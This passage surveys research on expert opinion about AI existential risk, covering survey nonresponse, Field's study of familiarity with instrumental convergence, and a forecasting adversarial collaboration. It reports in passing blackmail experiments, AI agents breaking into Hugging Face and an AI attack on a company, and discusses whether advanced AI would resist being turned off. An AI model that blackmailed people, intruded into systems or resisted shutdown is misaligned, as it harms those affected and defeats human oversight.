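About 85% of the researchers contacted in 2023 for Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) did not take part. A reader objected in a comment that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also suggested a bias towards alarm.

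If researchers who didn't reply were half as likely as those who did to call Russell's problem very important or among the most important, the share among everyone contacted would be about 31% rather than 54%.

A bias that large seems unlikely. The invitations described the survey vaguely, and most offered a $50 reward, which gave people a reason to answer even if they had no interest in AI risk. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add that most groups responded at similar rates. This evidence is helpful but indirect, since worried and unworried people within each group might still have replied at different rates. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings.

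The surveys also miss some of the people who know the newest systems best. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the extinction question to a Harvard audience at a public event on the subject. Their median answer before the event was about 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The gap suggests that the choice of respondents can matter, since most of the audience had presumably come because the topic already interested them. Slightly different wording and two more years of AI progress may explain part of the gap.

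### Do the doubters know the argument?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out whether researchers who reject the case for concern have found a flaw in it or have never come across it. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded.

Only 21% said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The study's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which doesn't match the detailed results.) But 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. Quite a few researchers seem to accept something like Omohundro's conclusion without being familiar with the term.

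People who knew the term were somewhat more worried. Among them, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. They were also less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23, and accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. It is equally possible that people read about AI safety because they are already worried. His survey also included safety researchers, who know the terms from their work and chose that work partly because they were worried.

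As part of the survey, Field gave each respondent one of four passages at random, including one by Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the data were too weak to show that the passages had any effect. If ignorance were the main reason for doubt, Russell's passage might have shifted opinions more. But the passage was short, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey.

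The more revealing result may be where the groups disagreed. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and these are the average ratings:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
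| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, at most about ten people, so their averages are rough. The groups hardly differ on whether a capable AI would try to preserve itself, but they differ much more on whether people could stop it. When Field asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one person named the belief that we can turn off badly behaved AIs, and another named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humanity.

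### Why long discussions change so few minds

Weeks of argument might change people's minds even if a short passage does not. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) examines the limits of adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Rosenberg works, ran such a project in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were all experts in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events.

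The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much. In Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), the journalist Dylan Matthews argues that missing information can't explain the gap, because the participants saw so much new information and so many opposing arguments. He attributes the gap to different expectations about the long-term future and disagreement about who bears the burden of proof.

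People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the risk if they place the burden of proof differently. Suppose two people both judge that an argument multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. One started at 1 in 40, because she thinks that creating something more capable than ourselves is dangerous until somebody proves otherwise, and she ends at about 20%. The other started at 1 in 10,000, because predictions of the end of the world have always been wrong, and he ends at about 0.1%.

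People who disagree about AI risk may also be considering different timescales. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. A forecaster who gives a tiny probability for this century may simply doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence by then.

The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed so strongly, so the size of the gap between them is not evidence about experts in general. Neither group persuaded the other, which suggests that an argument can be clear and well known and still leave many careful people unconvinced, whether or not it is sound.

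### Answers from before 2026

All these answers are older than the AI agents of 2026. AI Impacts collected its latest answers before Anthropic's blackmail experiments and about a year and a half before agents broke into Hugging Face.

A year of dramatic progress can change when researchers expect AI to surpass people without changing how dangerous they think it is. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, conducted before and after ChatGPT launched, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. By the end of 2024 it was 2042. But their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. News of an AI attack on a real company might affect opinions about danger more directly.

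In a small poll after the attack, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or higher. But 38% named malicious use by people as the main danger of the next ten years, and 28% named structural effects such as the concentration of power. Fewer chose AI systems that pursue goals contrary to human intentions. About 70% thought superintelligence would need a technological breakthrough.

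Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account of the same poll, reports that 30% of respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. We can't tell from the poll whether the attack changed anyone's mind, because it is too small and its questions are too different from those of AI Impacts.
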